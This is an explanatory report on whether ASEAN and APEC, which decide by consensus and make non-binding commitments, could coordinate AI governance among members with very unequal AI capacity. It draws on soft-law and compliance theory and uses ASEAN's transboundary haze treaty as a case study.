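# Can non-binding consensus bodies coordinate states with very unequal AI capacity?

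## How ASEAN and APEC reach decisions, and how unequal their members are in AI

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) are intergovernmental bodies whose members cooperate on trade, finance, technology and other subjects. ASEAN has eleven members, and APEC has 21, spread around the Pacific from Chile to Russia. Both work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Both rely mostly on commitments that no court or agency can enforce. How far such bodies could manage risks from artificial intelligence (AI) depends on their decision rules and on which members have the capacity to build AI.

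### ASEAN: consultation and consensus

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in August 1967. Brunei joined in 1984, and Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia followed in the 1990s. The January 2026 edition of the ASEAN Charter (ASEAN, 2007) lists Timor-Leste, the newest member. ASEAN has also built wider groupings, including ASEAN+3, which adds China, Japan and South Korea.

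The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* established ASEAN's legal framework. Its purposes include regional peace, a single market and an effective response to "transboundary challenges", a phrase broad enough to cover smoke from forest fires and, in principle, harm from AI. The members' heads of government meet twice a year as the ASEAN Summit, the supreme policy-making body. Below the Summit, ministers meet by subject. The chair rotates among the members each year in alphabetical order.

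A Secretariat in Jakarta supports ASEAN's work. The Secretary-General serves a single five-year term, monitors how members carry out their agreements and reports to the Summit, but cannot give orders to governments. Members fund the Secretariat in equal shares, so Laos contributes as much as Singapore. This protects their equal status, but in effect it also limits the budget to what the poorest members will pay.

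ASEAN's best-known principle is non-interference in members' internal affairs. The same article of the ASEAN Charter also requires members to abstain from any activity, including the use of their territory, that threatens the sovereignty or the political and economic stability of another member. These obligations can conflict, and the Charter has no rule for ranking them. If a government cites the second to complain about a neighbor's conduct, the neighbor can cite non-interference in response.

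Under Article 20, the "basic principle" of decision-making is consultation and consensus, which means that governments talk until nobody objects and do not vote. If ten members favor a measure and one opposes it, the measure fails unless the Summit chooses another way to make that decision, as Article 20 allows. But the Summit consists of the leaders of the same eleven states, and the Charter gives it no voting rule, so a determined objector can object there too.

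Article 20 of the Charter also sends serious breaches to the Summit "for decision". It lists no penalties and sets out no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and the accused state's leader has a seat at the Summit. Members can take disputes to mediation, to arbitration or through the procedures in a particular agreement. Disputes go to the Summit if they stay unresolved or if the losing side ignores the outcome.

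ASEAN can let willing members go ahead while leaving others free to join later, an arrangement it calls "ASEAN minus X". Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter allows this only for implementing economic commitments, and only "where there is a consensus to do so", so a reluctant state must first agree to let the others proceed. A common rule for AI services sold across borders might count as an economic commitment, but a limit on dangerous capabilities in AI models would be much harder to classify as one. Members could write a different decision rule into a new treaty, since Article 20 leaves the rules in other ASEAN agreements untouched, but every state to be bound would have to accept that rule at the outset.

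### APEC: voluntary action by "economies"

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue and remains much looser than ASEAN. Its aim is free and open trade and investment, which its leaders restated in 2020 in the Putrajaya Vision 2040, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), in *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation*. Its members are seven ASEAN states (Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam) plus Australia, Canada, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei) and the United States. The other four ASEAN states, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, are not APEC members.

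APEC calls its members "economies" because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, they deal with one another as economic entities. The word also lets Hong Kong and Taiwan take part alongside China without anyone having to settle whether they are states.

APEC members take on no treaty obligations. APEC describes itself as the only intergovernmental grouping that works to reduce trade barriers without asking its members for legally binding commitments. Instead of enforcement, it relies on "discussion and mutual support" (APEC, 2013). The support consists of economic and technical cooperation, such as training for officials from developing members. APEC has a small budget and staff. Its 21 members contribute $5 million a year in total, and about 60 people work at its Secretariat in Singapore, some of them diplomats on loan from their governments.

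One member can still stop the leaders from issuing a joint declaration, but it has less reason to, because a declaration creates no legal duty. A government with doubts can let the text through and then do little about it.

APEC's version of the opt-in group is the "pathfinder initiative". Leaders endorsed it in the 2001 *Shanghai Accord*, which gave members general permission to start a cooperative arrangement when they were ready. Elek, in *Pathfinder initiatives and APEC guiding principles for facilitation*, traces the idea to the earlier Bogor Declaration and adds that, for it to work, the first movers should design the arrangement with latecomers' interests in mind, so that others will want to join. A pathfinder is easier to start than an ASEAN minus X arrangement because the willing members do not need the others to agree to the principle each time. They are still not wholly free of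 the other members, because the leaders included consensus-based decision-making among the principles that pathfinders should observe.

The accord also strengthened peer review. Each APEC member writes an Individual Action Plan, which sets out the steps it intends to take toward the common trade goals. Leaders in Shanghai encouraged members to volunteer their plans for review by other members. Governments choose whether to be reviewed, and reviewers can comment but cannot require changes.

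### Soft law on three scales

Lawyers and political scientists call commitments of this sort soft law, meaning that they are not legally binding, or are so vague or unsupervised that they constrain little. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three scales on which an agreement can be softer or harder. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states. Precision is how unambiguously it defines what they must or must not do. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules. The paper's examples show that each scale can vary independently of the others.

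| Agreement or body | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven (G7) | Low | Low | Low |

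The two ozone agreements matter most for judging ASEAN. Both are treaties that bind the states that ratified them, but neither originally gave an outside body significant power to apply the rules. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is also binding, and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. Calling an agreement "legally binding" therefore places it on only one of three scales, the others being precision and delegation. Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude compliance from their definition, so that whether states do what they agreed to do remains a question to investigate.

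On these scales, the ASEAN Charter is close to the Vienna Convention. It is a ratified treaty, and members commit to passing the domestic laws needed to carry it out, but most of its language is general and the Summit has the final say. APEC's declarations score low on obligation and delegation, but their precision varies widely. The Shanghai Accord, for instance, included an exact target of cutting trade transaction costs across the region by 5 percent in five years, but no member had a legal duty to meet it.

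Scholars disagree about why the region's institutions bind their members so loosely. The political scientist Vinod Aggarwal and a co-author argue that ASEAN's founding norms consistently limit its ability to handle regional problems, even where it has developed new rules and procedures. Kahler (2000), in *Legalization as Strategy*, accepts that ASEAN and APEC rely little on formal law but doubts that legal culture or a uniform attachment to sovereignty explains this. ASEAN had by then adopted a formal procedure for settling disputes, while APEC continued to refuse one. Asian governments were also making more use of courts elsewhere. Their share of trade complaints rose from about 4 percent under the system that preceded the WTO to nearly 11 percent in the WTO's first years. Governments with a settled dislike of law would not behave this way. Kahler concludes that they choose legal rules where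 economic integration creates demand for them or where the rules serve their strategy.

The evidence is a generation old and comes mostly from trade, where a government that accepts a court's authority gets market access in return. Still, it suggests that soft rules are partly a choice, which governments can change. The ozone treaties began with a vague convention, and within a few years they added precise limits and then a procedure for dealing with states that missed them. It is less clear what would give governments a similar reason to harden rules on AI, and the answer probably differs between those that build the technology and those that buy it.

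### The gap in AI capacity

AI capacity means a state's computing power, AI developers, skilled people, and ability to test and regulate AI systems. Computing power is the easiest to count. It matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because developers train them on very large numbers of specialized chips.

The world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals about 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of account, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Customs and production data in *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker by the research group Epoch AI, indicate that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including China's domestically made chips. The other members of ASEAN and APEC, from South Korea to Papua New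 Guinea, share the remaining 18 percent or so with the rest of the world, including Europe, India and the Gulf states.

China is a distant second by these measures. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's AI data centers, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equal to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's computing power, which implies a total near two million H100 equivalents, or roughly 12 percent of Stanford HAI's world figure.

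Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated from data on chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A data center in Southeast Asia may therefore add little to the host country's capacity if a foreign company owns the machines and decides what runs on them.

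The companies that build frontier models also cluster in the United States and China. A chart by Dror Poleg, drawn from Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the two countries with nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier training as of August 2026. The American lead in revenue is also wide, as China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. China leads in patents. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts its share of AI patents at 69.7 percent and the American share at 14.2 percent, using figures from an earlier Stanford index. Patent counts are a poor measure of who can train a frontier model, but these shares leave only about a sixth for all other countries. Okolo and Raji also note that the United States attracts the largest share of elite AI researchers.

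Japan, South Korea and Singapore are middle powers, states that do not lead in frontier AI but have enough wealth, skill or diplomatic weight to influence rules. Japan was long a leader in conventional supercomputers, but Epoch AI found in a May 2025 survey of large AI clusters that it had only a marginal role, as did Germany and France. South Korea has weight because its companies make much of the advanced memory that AI chips need. Singapore's strength is in government. It published national AI strategies in 2019 and 2023 and, between the two, launched AI Verify, a toolkit for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy.

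The other ASEAN members trail Singapore by varying degrees. In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, Trajano (2025) found that Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines had national AI strategies or roadmaps, and that Brunei was preparing a strategy. Vietnam was promoting AI through a broader digital transformation program. As of September 2025, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos had neither a dedicated AI strategy nor a dedicated AI agency, though Cambodia had opened a consultation on a draft strategy that June.

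A written AI strategy is weak evidence that a government can test a model or supervise a company. One common measure of that ability is the Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights. In *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the index's 2023 edition, other indices and consultations with 23 stakeholders. They concluded that ASEAN members were implementing their AI policies unevenly and that those policies had few enforceable safeguards. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise describes the region's technological readiness as patchy.

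When decisions require consensus, this unevenness affects what the whole group can do. Trajano argues that ASEAN prefers soft law partly because many members are still catching up, and that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos could delay the region's readiness for binding rules if they fall further behind. A government that cannot yet supervise AI has good reason to oppose a rule requiring it to, and in ASEAN one member's opposition is enough to block the rule.

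APEC includes both leading AI states, the United States and China, together with Taiwan, where a single company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. An APEC agreement that its members kept would therefore have very high coverage, meaning the share of the risky activity that takes place in states that have joined an agreement and keep to it. But the United States and China can each block one. Neither country belongs to ASEAN, so ASEAN doesn't need their consent, but its agreements also cover almost none of the work on frontier models. ASEAN members mostly use models built elsewhere. Roupakia and colleagues recommend local efforts such as ThaiLLM in Thailand and ILMU in Malaysia as examples for members with less capacity, but these aim to reduce reliance on foreign systems and do not compete at the frontier.

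ASEAN states matter to the supply of chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the true destination of AI servers first shipped to Malaysia. Malaysia introduced new permit requirements in July 2025 to "close regulatory gaps", as the Taipei Times (2025) reported, after growing pressure from Washington to stop the suspected trade.

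## When a promise without penalties changes what a state does

Neither ASEAN nor APEC can punish a member that breaks its commitments. How much this matters depends on what the member promised and what it would gain by breaking the promise. Some promises hold without any penalty because each state does better by keeping them, while others don't change what states do even when every state keeps them.

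### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means that a state does what it agreed to do. Effectiveness is whether the agreement made states act differently than they would have without it. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, and old factories are closing, which will cut this to 85 anyway. If the government promises to reach 85 and does so, it complies fully, but the promise changes nothing. If it promises 60 and its efforts bring emissions down to 70, it breaks the promise, but emissions are 15 units lower than they would have been.

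*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) recounts that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. In a 1985 protocol to Europe's air pollution convention, governments agreed to cut sulfur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 level. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) reports that they had already made much of that cut when they adopted the protocol.

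High compliance may show only that states promised little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare such states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deep commitments are hard to sustain without penalties. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more if only the other does. If one cheats, the other abandons the deal for a fixed number of periods, so cheating is worthwhile only when the immediate gain exceeds what the cheat loses while the deal is off. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of the deal, so they need longer punishments. With the paper's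 numbers, two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but its punishment needs no court. One state withdraws its own cooperation, which a member of ASEAN or APEC could also do if it were willing to accept the losses. Individual states supplied the penalty in the case of oil tankers. From the 1950s to 1978, tankers discharged far more oil at sea than international rules allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after governments required separate ballast tanks, which are easy to check, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

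Trade rules and their enforcement also became stricter together. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, either side in a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also agreed that a ruling would take effect unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper cuts without this change.

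Chayes and Chayes, prominent members of what its critics call the managerial school, hold that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. More often the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or the necessary social and economic changes take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the harmful chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. When a state lacks the means to comply, training and money will achieve more than penalties.

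Lack of capacity does not always explain why states break their commitments. Rich states were often the main violators of international fishing limits, as Downs and colleagues point out, although these states could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Lack of capacity would be a plausible reason for Laos to miss a target on AI oversight, but a much less plausible one for the United States or China.

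Even when a state's behavior clearly changes, it is hard to show that a treaty caused the change. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that states write treaties for specific purposes and do not ratify them at random, so those purposes may explain the change just as well as the treaty does.

### Five types of problem

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon summarizes the view of cooperation theorists that issues such as trade, finance and arms control can have different strategic structures, which affect how likely states are to cooperate. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes five types of problem in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He had set out the incentives behind them in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

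| Type of problem | What decides the result | Example | What a promise without penalties can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Whether states choose the same rule | Language for pilots and air traffic controllers | Usually enough once states agree on the rule |
| Mutual restraint | Whether each state holds back if others do | Tariffs and arms limits | Fragile unless other states can retaliate |
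| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Greenhouse gas emissions | Modest, since each state can leave the work to others |
| Weakest link | The state that does least | Eradicating smallpox | Often enough for able states, while poor ones need help |
| Single best effort | The state that does most | Inventing a polio vaccine | Often unnecessary |

The types overlap, because some describe how contributions add up and others describe incentives. Protecting the ozone layer was a matter of total effort, since only the world's combined emissions counted. It was also a matter of mutual restraint, since each state might have preferred to keep using some of the chemicals while all the others banned them.

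A body without penalties works best for common standards. Suppose two states each gain 5 from sharing a standard, but each loses 2 by adopting it. If both adopt it, each is 3 better off. If only one does, it loses 2. A state that expects its neighbor to adopt the standard gains 3 by doing the same and nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to cheat. Both states will therefore keep a promise to adopt it without the threat of penalties, and the promise is useful because it assures each that the other will act. Gibraltar, for example, switched to driving on the right in 1929 without being threatened, to reduce accidents in its traffic with Spain.

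States can still quarrel over which standard to share. If the two states already use different standards and agree on one of them, the state that already uses it gains 5, while the other has to switch and gains 3. Either choice will last once they have made it, but each state will hold out for its own standard. A group can also get stuck with a poor standard, because no member wants to switch alone.

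When states agree to mutual restraint, each does best if the others hold back and it does not. If they face this choice only once, they give in to that temptation, even though all would be better off holding back, as Barrett (1999) explains. Repeated dealings help, especially in small groups. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes and one resumes polluting, the other can credibly threaten to do the same. This threat is less credible in a large group, because a government that resumes polluting to punish one offender also harms itself and every state that kept its promise. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, even after the United States declined to ratify it.

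States usually do something about total effort problems without any agreement, since the first cuts in pollution cost little. But they stop well short of what would be best for everyone, because each government counts only the benefits to itself. Barrett adds that when some states do more, others may do less in response, and polluting industries may move to states that have made no cuts.

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, since it required every country to eliminate the disease, and it shows that even strong incentives may not be enough. Eradication took about $98 million in international aid and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with the disease had a powerful reason to eliminate it, because success would end the need for vaccination. But some poor countries lacked the means, and Barrett calls the voluntary contributions from abroad miserly, although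 rich countries stood to save about $350 million a year.

A promise may be unnecessary when one actor can provide something that benefits everyone. An American charity funded the research behind both polio vaccines, and countries around the world then used them. Barrett's theory predicts this outcome whenever one state's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. But no rich country gains enough from vaccines for tropical diseases to pay for them alone, so several must agree to share the cost.

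### Paying a state to cooperate

In some cross-border problems, such as smoke from forest fires, one state bears the cost of preventing a harm and its neighbors get much of the benefit. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit to others from one state's conduct. Suppose a state must pay 10 to stop a harm, and doing so would gain it 4 and save each of two neighbors 6. The three together would be 6 better off (4 + 6 + 6 − 10), but the state that acts would lose 6 (4 − 10), so it has good reason to promise action and then do nothing.

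A side payment can change this by giving the state money, access or any other benefit that makes cooperation worthwhile. Here the state needs 6 to break even, and the two neighbors will together pay at most the 12 they save. Any total between those two figures can leave all three better off. If each neighbor pays 4, each state gains 2.

The promise holds only if the neighbors pay after the work is done. If they hand over the 8 in advance, the state can keep the money, skip the work and come out 8 ahead instead of 2. Each neighbor would also like the other to pay. If one drops out, the other must cover the full 6, which is all it saves, so it gains nothing from the deal.

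Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries, which had more to gain from saving the ozone layer, agreed in 1990 to cover the extra costs that developing countries would incur by complying. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions, and *Earth stewardship* credits that threat with part of the protocol's success. Jonathan Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009), an assessment of Barrett's book, explains that these restrictions hurt more as membership grew. A state whose trading partners had mostly joined did better by joining too, so the problem came to resemble that of adopting a common standard.

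### How consensus lowers the standard

When every member can block a decision, the least willing member sets the limit. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious program. Suppose four states prefer rules with strictness levels of 2, 4, 5 and 9. The first objects to anything above 2, so all four settle on 2. If the other three form an opt-in group, they can reach 4, the most the group's least willing member will accept. The last two alone could reach 5.

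A smaller group makes stricter commitments but covers less of the risky activity. If the four states carry out equal amounts of that activity and those outside the group do nothing, consensus among all four produces a total of 8, a group of three produces 12 and a group of two produces 10, so three is the best size in this example.

Downs and colleagues report that Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a plan against marine pollution by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution then increased. They suggest that many deeply cooperative bodies may have few members because a small group can exclude states that would often break the rules. They say they do not know whether states have to choose between deep cooperation and broad membership.

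Underdal's law applies less well to APEC declarations because a reluctant government can accept one and then ignore it. The wording of a declaration is therefore poor evidence of what the least willing member intends to do.

A voluntary group can sometimes hold together without an enforcer. In the models that *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes, members do more as the group grows and less when a state leaves. This rewards a state that joins and hurts one that leaves, though a departure also hurts the remaining members.

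### Coverage

An opt-in group's value depends on who is in it. Its coverage is a sum over the members:

coverage = (s₁ × c₁) + (s₂ × c₂) + … + (sₙ × cₙ)

Here s is a member's share of the risky activity, and c is its compliance, which ranges from 0 if it ignores the agreement to 1 if it follows it fully. States outside the agreement add nothing.

Suppose nine states that together account for 30 percent of the activity join, and one state with the other 70 percent does not. Coverage cannot exceed 30 percent, and if each of the nine complies at a rate of 90 percent, it is 27 percent. If the large state joined and complied at a rate of only 50 percent, it would add 35 percentage points, more than the other nine combined.

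By this arithmetic, an opt-in group can do worse than a weak consensus rule. In the four-state example, suppose the state that prefers a strictness of 2 has 80 percent of the activity. The other three can apply a strictness of 4 to the remaining 20 percent, which averages 0.8 across all activity. The consensus rule applies a strictness of 2 to all of it. If outsiders do nothing, the opt-in group does better only when its members have more than half of the activity.

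Counting participants can mislead. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. For coverage, their number matters less than their share of the activity being governed. Large states need reasons to join, stay and comply, which *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* treats as separate requirements for a climate agreement. Kyoto did not give the United States enough reason to join, and Barrett expected it to make no material difference to greenhouse gas concentrations as a result.

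Coverage does not measure depth, so an agreement that requires nothing new can score 100 percent. Coverage also falls if a risky activity relocates to a state outside the agreement, even though every member complies. The measure is most useful for total-effort problems. In a weakest-link problem, 97 percent coverage may still mean failure, while in a single-best-effort problem, one capable member may be enough.

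### Whether soft rules harden

A weak first agreement may be worth having if it leads to a stronger one. Chayes and Chayes describe this as a common strategy, in which governments start with obligations that almost everyone can meet and raise them as they gain experience. The ozone treaties became stricter quickly. The 1985 convention was vague, but in 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to end that use entirely by the same deadline. Europe's air pollution convention began in 1979 with a general agreement to cooperate, and governments added limits on sulfur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

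Chayes and Chayes think a promise without penalties can work partly because negotiations can change what governments take their interests to be, and partly because a commitment leads other states to expect compliance. They extend the point to non-binding texts such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In their view, it was one of several human rights agreements that helped bring about the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America.

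The environmental cases are less encouraging for ASEAN and APEC than they seem. Both conventions were legally binding from the start and mainly gained precision later, whereas an APEC declaration would have to become both binding and more precise. Although the sulfur protocol was much more precise than the convention before it, it largely recorded cuts that governments had already made.

Soft agreements might also delay stronger ones. A government can sign one to satisfy critics at home or abroad, with little intention of acting. Chayes and Chayes concede that some governments do this with human rights treaties. Signing may then relieve the pressure on the government to act. If the first agreement includes reluctant states to broaden its membership, each of them can later block a stricter version by withholding consensus.

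Chayes and Chayes cite the Mediterranean's 1976 convention and later protocols as another case of building rules step by step, while Downs and colleagues call the Mediterranean plan an embarrassing failure. Neither paper shows that a stronger treaty was achievable, so the case is better evidence that soft rules can stay soft than that they prevented stronger ones.

Cost explains part of the difference between success and failure. CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, as Anomaly points out, whereas replacing fossil fuels was much more expensive. Although Downs and colleagues emphasize enforcement, they think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Such changes can also undermine an agreement. In 1996, they wrote that the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons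 was weakening because the weapons had become relatively cheaper.

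## The haze agreement: a binding treaty without an enforcement body

ASEAN's best-known attempt to control a cross-border harm concerns haze, the smoke that drifts over Southeast Asia when forests and peatlands burn, mostly in Indonesia. Its members began with a non-binding plan in 1995 and signed a treaty in 2002. No outside body can enforce the treaty, but it is legally binding, unlike an APEC declaration, so if it has failed, the reason cannot be a lack of legal force.

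### How the smoke travels and who profits

Peat is partly decayed plant matter that builds up in waterlogged ground. Undisturbed peat is usually too wet to burn, but plantation companies and farmers drain it with canals to grow crops such as oil palm, and the dried peat catches fire easily. It can smolder underground for weeks, giving off thick smoke, and often only heavy rain puts it out.

Most large fires burn in the dry season, from about June to October, when southwesterly winds carry smoke from Sumatra to Singapore and the Malay Peninsula. Smoke from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, reaches the neighboring Malaysian state of Sarawak. Malaysian fires also contribute to the haze. *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Transboundary Haze Pollution* (Fu, 2026) answers questions from Singapore's parliament about peat fires in Johor, the Malaysian state closest to Singapore.

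Fire is the cheapest way to clear land because it saves the cost of machinery and labor. In the speech that introduced Singapore's haze law (Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment, 2014), the minister blamed companies that burn land for short-term profit and said that haze had become much worse as oil palm plantations spread. The minister also said that the main victims were the people living in the burning areas.

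Indonesia as a whole does not profit from haze at its neighbors' expense. The World Bank put the country's losses from the 2019 fires at about $5.2 billion (Sok, Peteru and colleagues, 2024, *Reflecting on Southeast Asia's transboundary haze response history*). Those who clear the land gain, while most of the losses fall on other people, many of them Indonesian. A side payment from the neighbors to the Indonesian government would therefore help only if the government could change the incentives of plantations and villages far from the capital.

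### From a voluntary plan to a treaty

ASEAN members set up a shared meteorological center in Singapore in 1993. Their 1995 Cooperation Plan on Transboundary Pollution created a task force on haze, but the plan did not prevent the fires of 1997 and 1998. The fires came during a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to Southeast Asia. By common estimates, they burned at least 4.5 million hectares. In 1997 ministers endorsed a Regional Haze Action Plan, which made the meteorological center the regional hub for tracking fires and issuing early warnings. Neither plan was legally binding.

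In June 2002 all ten ASEAN members at the time signed the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution (ASEAN, 2002). It took effect in November 2003, after Brunei, Malaysia, Myanmar, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam had ratified it. Indonesia, the main source of the smoke, had signed but not ratified, so the treaty bound the two main victims abroad, Malaysia and Singapore, but not Indonesia itself. No member could veto the treaty's entry into force, but Indonesia's absence had much the same effect, because the treaty covered very little of the activity that caused the haze.

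Indonesia's parliament approved the treaty in September 2014, twelve years after the government signed it. The government deposited the ratification with ASEAN on January 20, 2015, making Indonesia the last of the ten member states to join (*After Indonesia's Ratification*, 2015). The treaty has bound Indonesia since March 21 of that year. In *Presidential Agency and Indonesia's Ratification of the ASEAN Agreement*, Dannhauer (2024) examines the role of the country's presidents and concludes that the delay hindered effective collaboration.

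Indonesian politicians may have delayed ratifying the treaty because they expected membership to have consequences for them, if only embarrassment. They would have had little reason to resist it for so long if they had thought it would have no effect. Or haze may have ranked low among their priorities until a bad season made it urgent. In June 2013 Singapore's air pollution index reached 401, far into the range its government classes as hazardous, and Indonesia's president apologized to Singapore and Malaysia.

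### What the treaty requires

| Subject | What members promise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | To watch for fires and smoke and share data regularly (Articles 7 and 8) | An independent check on national figures |
| Prevention | To take measures that prevent and control fires (Article 9) | A limit on burning or smoke, and a deadline |
| Answering neighbors | To respond when an affected state asks for information (Article 4) | A duty to pay compensation |
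| Help | To mobilize their own equipment, staff and money, with the option of asking others for help (Articles 11 and 12) | A right to send firefighters without the host's consent |
| Disputes | To settle them by consultation or negotiation (Article 27) | A court, an arbitrator or a penalty |

Members must also pass whatever laws or regulations they need to carry out these duties, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution*.

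On the three scales of legalization, the treaty is high on obligation, low on precision and low on delegation, like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. This makes it a fair but imperfect test of binding rules without enforcement, because poor results could come from the vague wording as well as from the absence of a court. Even a court with full powers would struggle to apply Article 9, because the treaty does not specify how many fires, or how much smoke, would put a state in breach.

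The rule on help is clearer, and it allows the state where the fires are to decline. Indonesia did so in October 2026, during the worst haze for a decade, when Singapore offered to send firefighting help, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair* (2026).

The treaty provided for one new institution, a coordinating center to assess risks and help members work together, overseen by a committee of officials from the member governments. ASEAN formally introduced the center only in 2023, and by late 2024 seven members had signed a separate agreement to establish it. *ASEAN Leaders Discuss Business Activity Linked to Fire-Related Haze* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this agreement still had no legal effect in mid-November 2026 because it needs six ratifications. Vietnam's had arrived by July and Malaysia's on November 14, and Singapore had announced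 that it would follow within days. *Indonesia seeks stronger haze response ahead of ASEAN Summit* (Tanamal, 2026) reports that Indonesia, which will host the center, was pressing the others to ratify.

Slow procedure and low priority are more likely reasons for the center's 24-year delay than fear of losing sovereignty, since the center will have no power to inspect land or give orders. Without an enforcement body, nobody had the authority to insist that members finish even the uncontroversial parts of the treaty.

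### Forecasts that arrive in time

Monitoring has gone better than prevention. The Singapore center had extended its tracking of fires and haze from southern ASEAN to the whole region by 2002. Members have good reason to cooperate, because shared data helps each of them prepare and takes little effort to provide.

Singapore's weather service and environment agency issued an advisory about the risk of haze on May 29, 2026, which Fu (2026) discussed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Haze Task Force's Response Plans*. In June the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, forecast a high risk of severe haze, with the greatest danger in August and September, according to CNA's *High risk of severe haze for rest of 2026 amid El Nino* (2026). Singapore's air turned unhealthy on September 4, fourteen weeks after the official advisory. The government had enough time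 to get masks and shelters ready, but the forecasts gave it no power over fires in another country.

National reporting is weaker. At a 2023 policy meeting that Sok and colleagues describe, participants said that getting national monitoring and warning systems fully working was an unsolved problem. Indonesia announced that 202,000 hectares had burned by the end of July 2026, then published no new total for more than three months while the fires grew many times larger. Independent analysts used satellite images to fill the gap.

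### Severe fires before and after Indonesia joined

One estimate puts the economic losses from the six largest fire events between 2004 and 2015 at $93.9 billion. The last of these began a few months after the treaty became binding on Indonesia. About 2.6 million hectares burned in 2015, according to *Indonesia faces a wildfire catastrophe. Again* (Lang, 2026).

ASEAN responded in 2016 with a roadmap toward a haze-free region. Large fires returned in 2019, and in 2023 members adopted a second roadmap with the goal of eliminating cross-border haze by 2030.

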